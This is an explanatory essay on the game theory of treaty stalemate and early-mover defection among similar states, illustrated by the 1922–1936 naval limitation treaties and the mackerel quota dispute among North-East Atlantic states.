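# Why multilateral treaties break down: stalemate and early-mover defection among symmetric states

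## How agreements between states hold without an enforcer

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. States use treaties to limit weapons, share fish stocks, cut pollution and open markets, and many treaties last for decades. Others fail, and among states with similar power and interests they tend to fail in one of two ways. Either the governments never agree on terms, although each would prefer some agreement to none, or they agree and then one breaks or leaves the treaty before the rest, to gain a head start or for fear of falling behind. Multilateral treaties, which have three or more parties, have both problems, but the logic is easiest to follow with two states.

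Inside a country, the victim of a broken contract can go to court, and the authorities will collect the damages. States have no such authority above them. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can turn only to the United Nations Security Council, where five permanent members each hold a veto. Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* concludes that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because they cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without outside compulsion. The parties can still punish violations themselves, provided they find it worthwhile. Sandler's *Treaties* (2008) therefore treats treaty design as essential,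 since good design gives nations a motive to meet their obligations without enforcement.

### Symmetry, stalemate and defection

Two states are symmetric if they have the same options and the same payoffs, so that swapping them changes nothing. A payoff is everything a government gets from an outcome, in security, money or votes, combined into one number. Real states are only roughly symmetric. Two weak states can be symmetric, and two equally strong states can fail to be. For example, if two states have fleets of the same size, but one imports most of its food by sea and the other feeds itself, a limit on warships would hurt them to different degrees. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) ties a state's power on an issue to how much it loses without an agreement. The state that loses less is stronger in the negotiation, whatever the size of its army.

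In a stalemate, all parties prefer some agreement to none, but each holds out for better terms. This requires several workable deals that the parties rank differently. Game theorists use "deadlock" for a case with no such deal, because at least one party would rather have everybody defect than everybody comply. Both look like stalled talks from outside, but only in a stalemate does failure mean losing an agreement that all parties prefer to none.

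Defection means failing to do what an agreement requires, and it comes in at least three forms:

- **Secret violation.** The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and Russia acknowledged this only in 1992.
- **Open breach.** Germany announced in 1935 that it would conscript an army far larger than the Treaty of Versailles allowed.
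- **Lawful withdrawal.** The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving the notice that the treaty required.

A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty breaks no rule, but the other members still lose the benefit of its restraint. Forms of defection differ in how much warning the others get, and that warning matters a great deal.

Early-mover defection means breaking or leaving an agreement before the other states do, to gain a head start or to avoid being second. An early mover expects the others to follow and wants to be ahead when they do. This differs from free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A free rider wants the others to keep restraining themselves, and it may never have signed an agreement.

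### Three games from four payoffs

Suppose two symmetric states have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Each can comply or defect, and four letters stand for the payoffs a state can receive.

| | The other state complies | The other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This state complies** | C | S |
| **This state defects** | T | R |

C is the payoff when both states comply, T when a state alone defects, S when it alone complies, and R when both defect. The agreement is worth having only if C is greater than R. The problem it faces depends on how T and S rank relative to the other payoffs, and different rankings give three well-known games.

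| Game | Ordering | Example | What breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | T=5, C=3, R=1, S=0 | The gain from cheating, and fear of the other's cheating |
| Stag hunt | C > T > R > S | C=5, T=3, R=1, S=0 | Doubt about the other state |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | T=5, C=3, S=1, R=0 | A rush to commit first, so that the other must give way |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by defecting whatever the other state does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both states therefore defect and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both complied. Reassuring a state that its partner will comply does not help, because defecting then gains it 2, compared with 1 when it is certain its partner will defect.

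The stag hunt is named after a parable of Rousseau's in which a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. They will all eat well if everyone stays in place, but any of them can run off after a rabbit and let the stag escape. No hunter wants to leave if the others are sure to stay (C > T), but each wants to leave if the others are about to. With the table's numbers, a state should comply if it thinks the chance that the other will comply is at least one in three. The general threshold is (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]. If complying alone becomes dangerous, so that S is −7 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 80%. A false report about the other side's laboratories could then end the agreement, even though neither government has become greedier and both still prefer the agreement to any other outcome.

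In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than collide. Likewise, a state that sees its rival irrevocably committed to defection will comply, so both states have a reason to commit first. Symmetry makes this worse because nothing about two identical states determines which should yield. If neither can commit and both choose by the same rule, the only stable rule is to randomise. With these payoffs, each complies a third of the time, and both defect in four cases out of nine.

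A state may therefore defect to gain a head start or because it fears being second, and either motive can exist without the other. If T > C, a state does better by breaking a working agreement than by keeping it. If R > S, a state that expects the other to defect does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma contains both motives, the stag hunt only the fear, and chicken only the temptation. A government that misjudges which game it is in will choose the wrong remedy, for instance by reassuring a state that is tempted rather than afraid.

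Often nobody knows which ordering holds. Oye cites a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts who see conflict should suspect that the states have no common interest before they ask why the states missed a chance to cooperate. Fearon doubts that issues should be sorted into two-by-two games at all. He argues that most of the work is deciding what the states' preferences are and what "cooperate" means, and that the theory helps with neither. In his view, states nearly always face a bargaining problem over which deal to adopt, and then the problem of enforcing it. That seems right, and it means the table describes only the temptation to break a particular agreement once the terms are set, not how the parties reached those terms.

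### Repetition and late discovery

The prisoner's dilemma ends in defection when it is played only once. But states usually expect to deal with each other again, and a state that cheats now may suffer for it later. Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for how much the future counts in a present decision.

The discount factor, d, is the weight a state gives to a payoff one round later. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, relate it to the interest rate. With no risk and free access to credit, d equals 1 divided by 1 plus the interest rate per round. The risk that the benefits will stop lowers d further. A government that discounts at 5% a year and sees a 10% chance each year that the arrangement will lapse has a d of about 0.86.

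Suppose both states follow a harsh rule: comply until someone defects, then defect forever. A state that keeps the agreement gets C in every round, which is worth

C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d).

A state that cheats gets T once and R ever after, worth

T + dR / (1 − d).

Compliance pays if the upper sum is at least as large as the lower. Multiplying through by (1 − d) gives C ≥ (1 − d)T + dR, and rearranging gives

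d ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator, T − C, is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator, T − R, is the difference between the best payoff and the punishment payoff. With T=5, C=3 and R=1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. S does not appear because a state that cheats never receives it, though a state that fears its partner may cheat will still consider S.

Firms that keep prices high without a contract have the same problem, since competition law will not enforce their understanding either. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that split a profit equally. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit once, and then a price war reduces both firms' profits to zero. With these payoffs, the formula again gives a threshold of one half.

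A threshold of 0.5 is very easy to meet. It would take an interest rate of 100% per round to make a state too impatient. But the calculation assumes that the other state sees the violation and answers it in the very next round. Let k be the number of rounds that a violator enjoys T before the answer comes, so that the simple case is k = 1. Cheating is now worth T for k rounds and R from then on, and the same algebra yields

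d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

| Rounds before the answer (k) | Lowest d at which compliance pays | Equivalent interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 9% |

The government with a d of 0.86 would keep the agreement if violations stayed hidden for four years but break it if they stayed hidden for five, with no change in its character or interests. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2007), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, show the same effect for firms that fix their prices for several periods, because a firm that cheats profits until its rivals can react. In Fearon's continuous-time version, the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag must stay below a ceiling that depends on the payoffs, so inspectors who halve the lag offset a doubling of the discount rate. His lag includes the time a government takes to respond as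 well as the time it takes to discover a violation, so satellite photographs are of little use to a government that needs three years to restart a production line.

The three forms of defection differ in their lag, k. A secret violation has a long lag, while an open breach has a short one, set by the time the other states need to respond. Lawful withdrawal with a notice period can bring k close to zero, because the others may prepare while the departing state is still complying. If they can match its defection at once, the departing state never collects T, and it gains nothing by leaving as long as C is greater than R. A state that gives notice anyway has probably concluded that its payoffs have changed, that others are about to defect, or that the notice period is too short for the others to catch up.

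The terms of the deal also affect whether it holds. Suppose two equally placed states split the benefits of compliance 4 to 2 instead of 3 to 3. With T and R unchanged, the favoured state needs a d of only 0.25, but the other needs 0.75. The agreement fails if either state defects, so its strength depends on the state more tempted to do so. Fearon proves more generally that when states have equal costs of having no agreement, a more even deal is easier to enforce.

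Permanent punishment is a convenient assumption, but few governments would carry it out. Shorter punishments also work but require more patience. The threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to about 0.54 if the victim defects for three rounds before forgiving, and to 0.62 if it defects for two. If it defects for only one round, no degree of patience is enough. Forgiveness still makes sense when rivals' moves are hard to observe. Ivaldi and colleagues point out in the 2007 study that bad luck can then look like cheating, so temporary price wars make more sense than endless ones. The same leniency would make sense in an arms treaty if an inspector raised a false alarm.

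A threat is also credible only if the victim would want to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, because a state facing a defector prefers defecting to cooperating alone. In chicken the state prefers to cooperate even then, so a threat of endless mutual defection is hard to believe. Oye notes that repetition can harm cooperation in chicken, since each driver may refuse to swerve now to build a reputation for later rounds. He argues that a believable policy of answering like with like can offset this, because a driver who refuses to swerve now can then expect collisions later.

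Governments have some control over all these quantities. Oye's examples include buying defensive weapons, which lowers a state's own gain from a surprise attack and its rival's fear of one. Another is carrying out a reduction in stages, so that a state that cheats can gain only one stage's worth before the others stop, and risks losing the remaining stages. He is less hopeful about how governments work internally. Retaliation has to be flexible, but arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint. Parties may also disagree about what counts as a violation, as Washington and Moscow did over the terms of détente.

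### Last rounds and final prizes

All of this relies on there being a next round to lose. Suppose the two states know that their tenth round will be the last. In round ten there is no future to protect, so both defect. In round nine both know that round ten is lost whatever they do, so good behaviour buys nothing and they defect there as well. The reasoning runs back to round one, and cooperation never starts. (In a stag hunt it need not unravel, since a state that trusts its partner prefers to comply even in the final round.)

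Most scholars of international relations do not worry much that cooperation will unravel from a known last round. Oye observes that governments rarely know which round is the last, and that this uncertainty is enough to make future rounds matter to them. Fearon also gives the problem little weight, because the result fails under small changes in the assumptions, such as when not all players know the final date. The parties to a treaty also usually continue to deal with each other after it expires.

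A prize that ends the game is harder to dismiss. Oye gives the example of surprise attack. When offence has the advantage, an attack alters the options and payoffs of every later round, so the attacker is in something close to a single-play game. Ivaldi and colleagues (2007) study a milder case, in which an innovation may arrive in any period and wipe out the existing firms. Firms that expect a short life care less about future retaliation. If the chance of such an innovation is 20% per period, the level of patience two firms need to sustain the arrangement rises from 0.5 to 0.625. At 50%, no amount of patience is enough.

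That innovation comes whether or not anyone cheats. The worse case for states is one in which cheating itself may win a lasting advantage. Keep the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that a violator has some chance of making its lead permanent, so that it receives 5 in every later round instead of the punishment payoff of 1. If the chance is one in four, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it is one in two, cheating is the better choice at every d below 1. A patient state is then no safer a partner than an impatient one, because patience raises the value of a permanent lead as well as the value of continued cooperation. Its rival can make the same calculation and will be afraid of complying alone.

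Whether a state can gain a decisive advantage by defecting first depends on the response window, the time a complying state has to respond to a violation before its position is lost. If the other states detect the violation and respond within that window, the threat of retaliation can sustain the agreement, as in a repeated game. But if detection takes longer than the window, the threat cannot deter a violation, even if the victim fully intends to retaliate.

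### Possible agreements and actual ones

Even when states are patient and detect defection quickly, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. The central result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In its usual form, it applies to a game that repeats with no known end. If the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. The pattern must be feasible, and each player must get more than the minimum it could secure for itself if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. In the example, that minimum is 1.

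Steady compliance, at 3 each, passes the test. So does an arrangement in which one state always complies while the other defects every second round, which averages 1.5 for the first state and 4 for the second. Permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium, at every level of patience. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge in their 2003 report that theory identifies the equilibria open to an industry but does not predict which will emerge. When future rounds matter more to states, they could enforce a wider range of deals, and so they also have more to disagree about.

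The historical record may make the prisoner's dilemma look less important than it is. Fearon argues that governments do not negotiate seriously where they expect no agreement to be enforceable, so the hard cases seldom reach negotiation and even less often produce treaties. This could explain why several studies he cites found little fear of cheating in real negotiations. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, saw hardly any sign of it in the economic bargaining at the 1978 Bonn summit. Other scholars report that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states choose commitments only as deep as they think they can enforce, which would produce high compliance with shallow treaties. Fearon proposes studying a whole issue, such as arms control, over many years, including periods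 when nobody was negotiating.

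## Naval limits from 1922 to 1936 and the dispute over ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, after three months of talks in Washington, they and two smaller naval powers, France and Italy, signed a treaty that stopped most of this work. Its limits on battleships held for nearly fifteen years. But it covered only part of each fleet, and attempts to limit the rest led to two stalemates, one between Britain and the United States and one between France and Italy. Japan then ended the treaty by giving notice.

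### What the Washington Treaty limited

The main limits applied to capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun larger than 8 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series). Each party could replace its old capital ships only up to a fixed total.

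| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Historians usually write the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, though the French and Italian tonnages were closer to 1.67. The parties could not lay down any capital ships for ten years, with a few named exceptions. They had to disable surplus ships within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen.

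The treaty provided for no inspectors, but it required each navy to report the keel date and dimensions of every replacement ship. A battleship also took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. Rivals could therefore have detected a violation early enough to start ships of their own before the violator's entered service. The cheating that did occur was on a smaller scale. Japan and Italy, for example, reported 10,000 tons for several cruisers that displaced around 11,000 tons or more.

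Japan held out for a 10:10:7 ratio but accepted a smaller share when the Americans and British let it keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific (Zagare, 2021, *Multilateral Arms Races*). Japan was the weaker bargainer because it had more to lose from an arms race. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who headed its delegation, also recognised that the limits would make the Americans shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

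The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Competition moved into these classes, and Time magazine observed in 1927 that the size limit had produced a new type of "super-cruiser", as navies built up to it.

### Britain and the United States at Geneva

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge proposed extending the Washington ratios to the remaining classes of warship. France declined to take a full part, partly because it feared having to accept parity with Italy in these classes too, and Italy followed its example. Britain, Japan and the United States began talks in Geneva on 20 June and ended them without agreement on 4 August.

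Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*, reconstructs the British position from Cabinet and Admiralty papers. The Americans proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each, and Japan to three-fifths of that. The British wanted to divide cruisers into two classes, applying the 5:5:3 ratio to heavy cruisers and limiting light ones to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. They claimed 70 cruisers for themselves, totalling about 600,000 tons, twice the most the Americans had proposed. The British delegation estimated that the American plan would leave the Empire with about 30 cruisers.

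The Admiralty reached the number 70 by allowing five cruisers for every three capital ships, which gave 25 to work with the battle fleet. It then added 45 to protect merchant shipping, based on the length of the sea routes and the traffic on them. By the same method, the United States needed 47 (25 and 22) and Japan needed 21 (15 and 6). These figures show why the British thought equal totals would not give equal strength. If each navy first assigns cruisers to protect trade, the numbers left for battle are as follows:

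| Cruisers allowed to each navy | Left for the British battle fleet | Left for the American battle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 2 | 25 |
| 70 | 25 | 48 |

Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Cabinet that Britain's navy was its life, while America's was only for prestige. "Parity for the former is supremacy for the latter," he wrote. Other ministers heard the same argument in operational terms, that British cruisers had to spread out across the world while American ones could concentrate anywhere.

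The Americans had no reason to accept a rival's estimate of what they needed. They had few overseas bases, so they wanted large cruisers with the range to cross the Pacific, and they suggested they might build 25 ships of 10,000 tons. William Bridgeman, who led the British delegation, replied that such a ship was two and a half times as powerful as any cruiser with 6-inch guns. The British feared that if the two navies had equal tonnage, and the Americans used theirs for large ships while Britain built many small ones, Britain would lose the gun battles. The Americans could complain that they were starting from behind, since their expert, Admiral Hilary Jones, acknowledged in a June 1927 news report, *Disarmament Conference*, that the British were much stronger in fairly new cruisers. To match 70 British cruisers, the United States would have had to build on a scale that a limitation treaty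 was supposed to prevent.

The United States and Britain each offered to concede the point that mattered less to them. The American delegate Hugh Gibson said, in the news report *Thorny Problem*, that he would take the lowest tonnage that Britain and Japan could accept, provided they agreed to the ratio. The British Cabinet would concede the ratio but not the level, and decided to say that Britain would build the cruisers it needed and would not try to hold the United States to fewer. A treaty that met both countries' demands would have let each build 70 cruisers, and British ministers saw that this meant more cruisers rather than fewer.

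It is less clear that this was a stalemate rather than a deadlock. Szudarek finds that most British ministers thought a breakdown a lesser evil than the American terms, but this shows only that they disliked that particular deal. Better evidence is the agreement the same two governments reached less than three years later, at the London Naval Conference of 1930. Britain came down from 70 cruisers to about 50. The Americans accepted 18 large cruisers to Britain's 15, and less tonnage than Britain in small ones. The treaty also let the United States exchange any of its last three large cruisers for small ones, at 15,166 tons per large cruiser.

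Both countries had changed governments by then, and the Depression had begun, so the payoffs may have changed as well as the bargaining. The three governments had also held no preliminary talks before Geneva, and the British had kept their plan secret to surprise the Americans. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a historical study, reports that governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement and should only advise. Poor preparation probably explains much of the bad temper at Geneva, but not why 70 cruisers and parity were so hard to reconcile.

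### France and Italy at London

France and Italy had accepted equal capital-ship tonnages at Washington. At London, Italy demanded parity with France in every class. It would accept any total, however low, as long as no other continental European power had a higher one. France asked for around 725,000 tons across all classes and refused to concede parity.

France had to defend Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts and long sea routes to its colonies, while Italy could keep nearly its whole fleet in the Mediterranean. If each country had 400,000 tons and France had to station 150,000 of them elsewhere, Italy would have 400,000 tons in the Mediterranean against France's 250,000. If France instead had 550,000 tons, the two would be equal there, but Italy would have formally accepted second place. No pair of totals could satisfy both the Italian government, which wanted equal status, and the French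 government, which wanted equal strength in the Mediterranean.

The French offered to accept less in return for a security pact in which other powers would promise help, but Britain and the United States were unwilling to promise military support. This dispute may therefore have been closer to deadlock than the Anglo-American one, because without a guarantee France may well have preferred no agreement to parity. A guarantee would have made a deal possible, but two powers outside the dispute would have had to provide it.

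Only Britain, Japan and the United States accepted the London treaty's limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty. An attempt in 1931 to settle the Franco-Italian quarrel failed. Italy laid down two 35,000-ton battleships in October 1934, and France started one of its own a year later.

### Bargaining as a war of attrition

Fearon's model of cooperation shows why governments may hold out for years over terms that matter less to them than reaching an agreement. In the first phase, two states bargain over two possible deals. Either deal would be better for both states than none, but each state prefers a different one, and the talks end when one side gives way. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, because delay hurts both sides and the winner is whoever holds out longer. In the second phase, the states play the repeated prisoner's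 dilemma described earlier, under the terms they chose.

Suppose that conceding the disputed point gives a state a deal worth 4, while winning it gives a deal worth 6. Every year without agreement costs each side 0.5. Ignore discounting for the moment. By waiting a little longer, a state risks paying more for delay but may gain the extra 2 if its rival gives in. If the rival were certain to hold out for years, the state should concede now. If the rival were about to concede, it should wait. In the symmetric equilibrium neither knows when the other will concede, and waiting is worth exactly what it costs. If the rival concedes at a rate of λ per year, this requires

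2λ = 0.5, so λ = 0.25.

Each side concedes at a rate of 0.25 a year, so the combined rate is 0.5 and the expected delay is 1 / 0.5 = 2 years. Now suppose the same terms will bind for five times as long, so that conceding is worth 20 and winning is worth 30. Each year of delay still reduces each side's payoff by 0.5.

| | Shorter agreement | Agreement that binds five times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Value of conceding | 4 | 20 |
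| Value of winning | 6 | 30 |
| Gain from winning | 2 | 10 |
| Rate at which each side concedes, per year | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected delay | 2 years | 10 years |
| Chance of no agreement after five years | 8% | 61% |

The delay creates no value, and in the shorter case the two sides together expect to lose 2 years × 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is the whole gain they are fighting over. On average each ends up with 4, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. They could avoid this loss if both knew in advance which of them would yield, but, as in the game of chicken, they can't tell because they are symmetric.

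Fearon includes discounting. Let the first state get x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while the second gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Let c₁ and c₂ be their yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the discount rate. If the dispute is not settled at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Halving r doubles the expected delay. A longer shadow of the future therefore makes an agreement easier to keep but slower to reach, because a patient state expects to live with the terms for a long time and will wait for better ones.

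Patient states can still agree quickly. In one of Fearon's examples, with a 10% discount rate and heavy losses from delay, the states agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium. Delay can also show that a state is strong on the issue. If each state knows how much it loses without an agreement but not how much its rival loses, the one that loses less holds out longer. In Fearon's model of this case, the expected delay is about 1/r, where r is the discount rate, or roughly ten years at 10%.

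Fearon's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's payoffs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. With hidden information, the models differ on whether patience causes delay. Fearon defends his assumption by arguing that governments often find new offers hard to produce, since each requires a fresh consensus among ministries and interest groups. The Franco-Italian dispute fits the two-deal version fairly well, because Italy either had parity or did not. Fishing shares, by contrast, are much easier to divide, at least on paper. The cruiser dispute fits less well, because the two governments ended it by finding a third deal.

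Fearon's own evidence comes mostly from outside naval history. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority expired. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued for holding out rather than giving up the American lead in the arms race for little in return, because he expected the Soviet economy to falter first. The evidence for the effect of patience itself is thinner. Fearon admits that he cannot measure governments' discount rates, so he relies on broad comparisons. Border disputes, where a settlement may last for generations, often drag on for decades, while central banks quickly agree to joint currency interventions that may last only weeks.

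The London treaty also supports his argument. British naval leaders accepted 50 cruisers only until the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and a concession that binds for under seven years is easier to make than a permanent one. But the dispute returned as expiry approached, and Britain again asked for 70 cruisers when talks reopened in 1934.

### What a third navy adds

Fearon's model has two states, but any cruiser limit that Britain and the United States chose at Geneva would also have affected Japan. If they had 70 cruisers each, a 5:3 ratio would have allowed Japan 42. Japan wanted 5:3.5, and British ministers heard that it would demand 50 cruisers. The Admiralty would then have required more than 70, which would have raised Japan's claim again.

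Zagare works out the incentives in an arms race among three identical states. Each state that refrains from arming produces benefits worth 2, which all three share equally, but it alone loses 1.

| States that refrain | Payoff to each that refrains | Payoff to each that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A state gains 1/3 by arming whatever the others do, so this is a three-person prisoner's dilemma. But if two states refrain and the third arms, the two still do better than if all three arm. Zagare, following the political theorist Norman Schofield, calls such a pair a cooperative coalition. A group of m states among n gains from restraint when m is greater than n/B, where B is the ratio of the benefit to the cost. With three states, a pair is enough if B is above 1.5. If B is above 3, each state refrains out of self-interest, so there is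 no dilemma.

The pair can then offer the third state concessions in return for restraint. If the third state joins, the total payoff rises from 2 to 3. The pair can give it 5/3, which is more than the 4/3 it had outside, and still keep 2/3 each instead of 1/3. Zagare finds this pattern in the naval conferences. At Washington, the Americans and British agreed first and then made concessions to Japan. At Geneva, they could not agree on what parity meant, so the coalition never formed and Japan could benefit from their disagreement. They settled their differences before London and again made concessions to Japan.

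The order of events fits the model, but the payoffs fit less well. In the model, the last state to join gets the best deal, whereas Japan received three-fifths of the others' capital-ship tonnage. The model also assumes that states can transfer benefits as easily as money, but battleships and promises about Pacific bases are poor substitutes for money. Even after the payment, each founder could get 4/3 by arming alone, so the agreement still needs enforcement.

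Zagare's payoffs also explain why the London treaty put so little pressure on France and Italy. Fearon suggests that in talks among several states, the danger of being left out discourages states from holding out. This holds for a trade bloc, since outsiders lose markets. In an arms agreement, the outsider benefits from the members' restraint and remains free to build. In the table, it gets 4/3 outside and only 1 inside, unless the members compensate it for joining.

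In 1927, Bridgeman had wanted a clause that would let Britain revise its limits if France or Italy built more ships. The 1930 treaty included such a clause, known as the escalator clause. If new ships built by a country outside the limits threatened a member's security, that member could raise its own tonnage after telling the other two why and by how much. They could then raise theirs proportionately. This is a matching clause, a provision that loosens a party's commitment when a rival does not observe a comparable one. It made the limits safer for Britain to accept, but a Mediterranean arms race could now raise the totals in the Pacific.

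### Japan's withdrawal

The London treaty extended the pause in building capital ships. The parties gave up their right to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy could still build some tonnage they had not yet used (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan got about 60% of the American total in large cruisers, 70% in small ones and equality in submarines. Many Japanese naval officers found even this humiliating, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted it.

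In the 1934 talks, Japan asked for the same upper limit for all the main navies. The Americans objected that they had two oceans to defend, so equal totals would give Japan control of the western Pacific. Churchill had made much the same argument in 1927 against parity with the United States.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Treaty. The treaty was due to run until the end of 1936, and then indefinitely unless a party had given two years' notice, which would end it for all five parties. Japan attended a further conference in London that opened in December 1935, but left in January 1936 when the others again rejected a common limit. Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that restricted the size and guns of new ships but not each fleet's total tonnage.

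Japan left first, but its exit is a poor example of early-mover defection. Its notice gave the other powers two years to prepare and freed them from the limits on the same day as Japan. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired, while Japan laid down its first new one, the *Yamato*, that November. Japan also had little reason to fear that Britain or the United States would break the treaty first, since both wanted to keep some limits.

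Japan had also objected to its ratio long before it gave notice, asking for 70% in 1921 and wanting the same in 1927. Fearon's model predicts that the state with the worse terms will be more tempted to leave, and will accept them only while the alternative is bad enough. In 1922 Katō thought that an unrestricted race would leave Japan worse off than an unequal treaty. By 1934 Japan's leaders no longer thought so. In the notation of the payoff table, R, the payoff from mutual defection, had risen above C, the payoff from compliance. A state in that position has no reason to keep the agreement, even if it is sure that the others will comply.

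Japanese leaders were probably wrong about the naval race. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised expanding the fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not hope to match. But Japanese leaders also valued formal equality and freedom of action, and the ratio denied them both. Japan's withdrawal is therefore mainly a case of an unequal party rejecting its share, and it offers little evidence about how symmetric states behave. Hall's (1982) Oxford thesis on the treaties distinguishes the earlier Anglo-American rivalry from the later threats posed by Japan and Germany. The stalemate at Geneva belongs to the earlier period and is better evidence of how near-equals behave.

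Japan did seek a head start in one case, the *Yamato* class of battleships. Its designers had begun work in 1934, and they made the ships far larger than any American battleship that could pass through the Panama Canal. The government kept secret that they would displace more than 60,000 tons. The 1936 treaty allowed its members to exceed their limits if an outsider did, and in 1938, when Japan would not say what it was building, they raised the maximum for a battleship from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

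## The mackerel fishery without agreed shares

Governments in the North-East Atlantic have argued since about 2010 over how to divide the mackerel catch, and each has set its own quota in the meantime. They mostly agree on a limit for the total catch, but their stalemate over shares has led them to exceed it. Another year of talks over naval ratios would do little harm, because warships take years to build, but fishing continues while governments negotiate.

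A coastal state controls the fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Mackerel migrate through the waters of six coastal parties: the EU (which negotiates as one party), the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. They also cross international waters, where Russia takes most of its catch. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much mackerel all the fleets together should catch the next year. The governments then try to agree on a total allowable catch, or TAC.

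In October 2024 the six parties adopted the ICES figure of 576,958 tonnes as the total catch for 2025, according to *Regulering av fisket etter makrell i 2026* (2025), a paper by Norway's fisheries directorate (Fiskeridirektoratet). They had never agreed on how to divide the total, and talks on shares continued into the spring and failed. With no agreed shares to exceed, governments declared quotas for the year that came to 760,714 tonnes, 32% above the agreed total.

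### Shares and claims since 2014

Iceland caught 4,222 tonnes of mackerel in 2006 and 112,286 in 2008, as the stock spread north and west. The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Both countries wanted shares that matched their increased catches, but the EU and Norway refused. The catch figures come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), the scientific advice for 2026.

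Four-party talks broke down in Edinburgh in March 2014. The EU and Iceland blamed Norway's position on the total allowable catch, according to Agence Europe's *Negotiations on management of mackerel stocks break down* (2014). A week later the EU, Norway and the Faroes signed a five-year arrangement without Iceland, whose foreign minister expressed surprise, as The Local's *Norway strikes mackerel quota deal with EU* (2014) reports. The three set aside 15.6% of the catch for other parties, mainly with Iceland in mind. They later extended the arrangement, but it lapsed at the end of 2020, when the UK also left the EU's fisheries policy.

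| Party | 2014–2020 arrangement | Share claimed after it lapsed | December 2025 arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 49.3%, including the UK | About 21.5% | Not a party |
| UK | Within the EU's share | 27.8% | 25.36% |
| Norway | 22.5% | 35% in 2021, 31% in 2025 | 28.24% |
| Faroe Islands | 12.6% | 19.6% in 2021 | 13.35% |
| Iceland | Not a party | 16.5% in 2021 | 12.50% |
| Greenland | Not a party | Set its own quota | Not a party |
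| Russia | Not a party | 22.5% in 2026 | Not a party |
| Left for non-members | 15.6% | – | 20.55% |

The first column is calculated from the 2015 tonnages published by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers. In the second column, the UK figure is its share under its post-Brexit agreement with the EU, and the EU figure is the rest of their old joint share. Even if the UK and the EU claimed no more than that joint share in 2021, the claims of the five largest coastal parties added up to 120% of the catch, not counting anything taken by Greenland and Russia.

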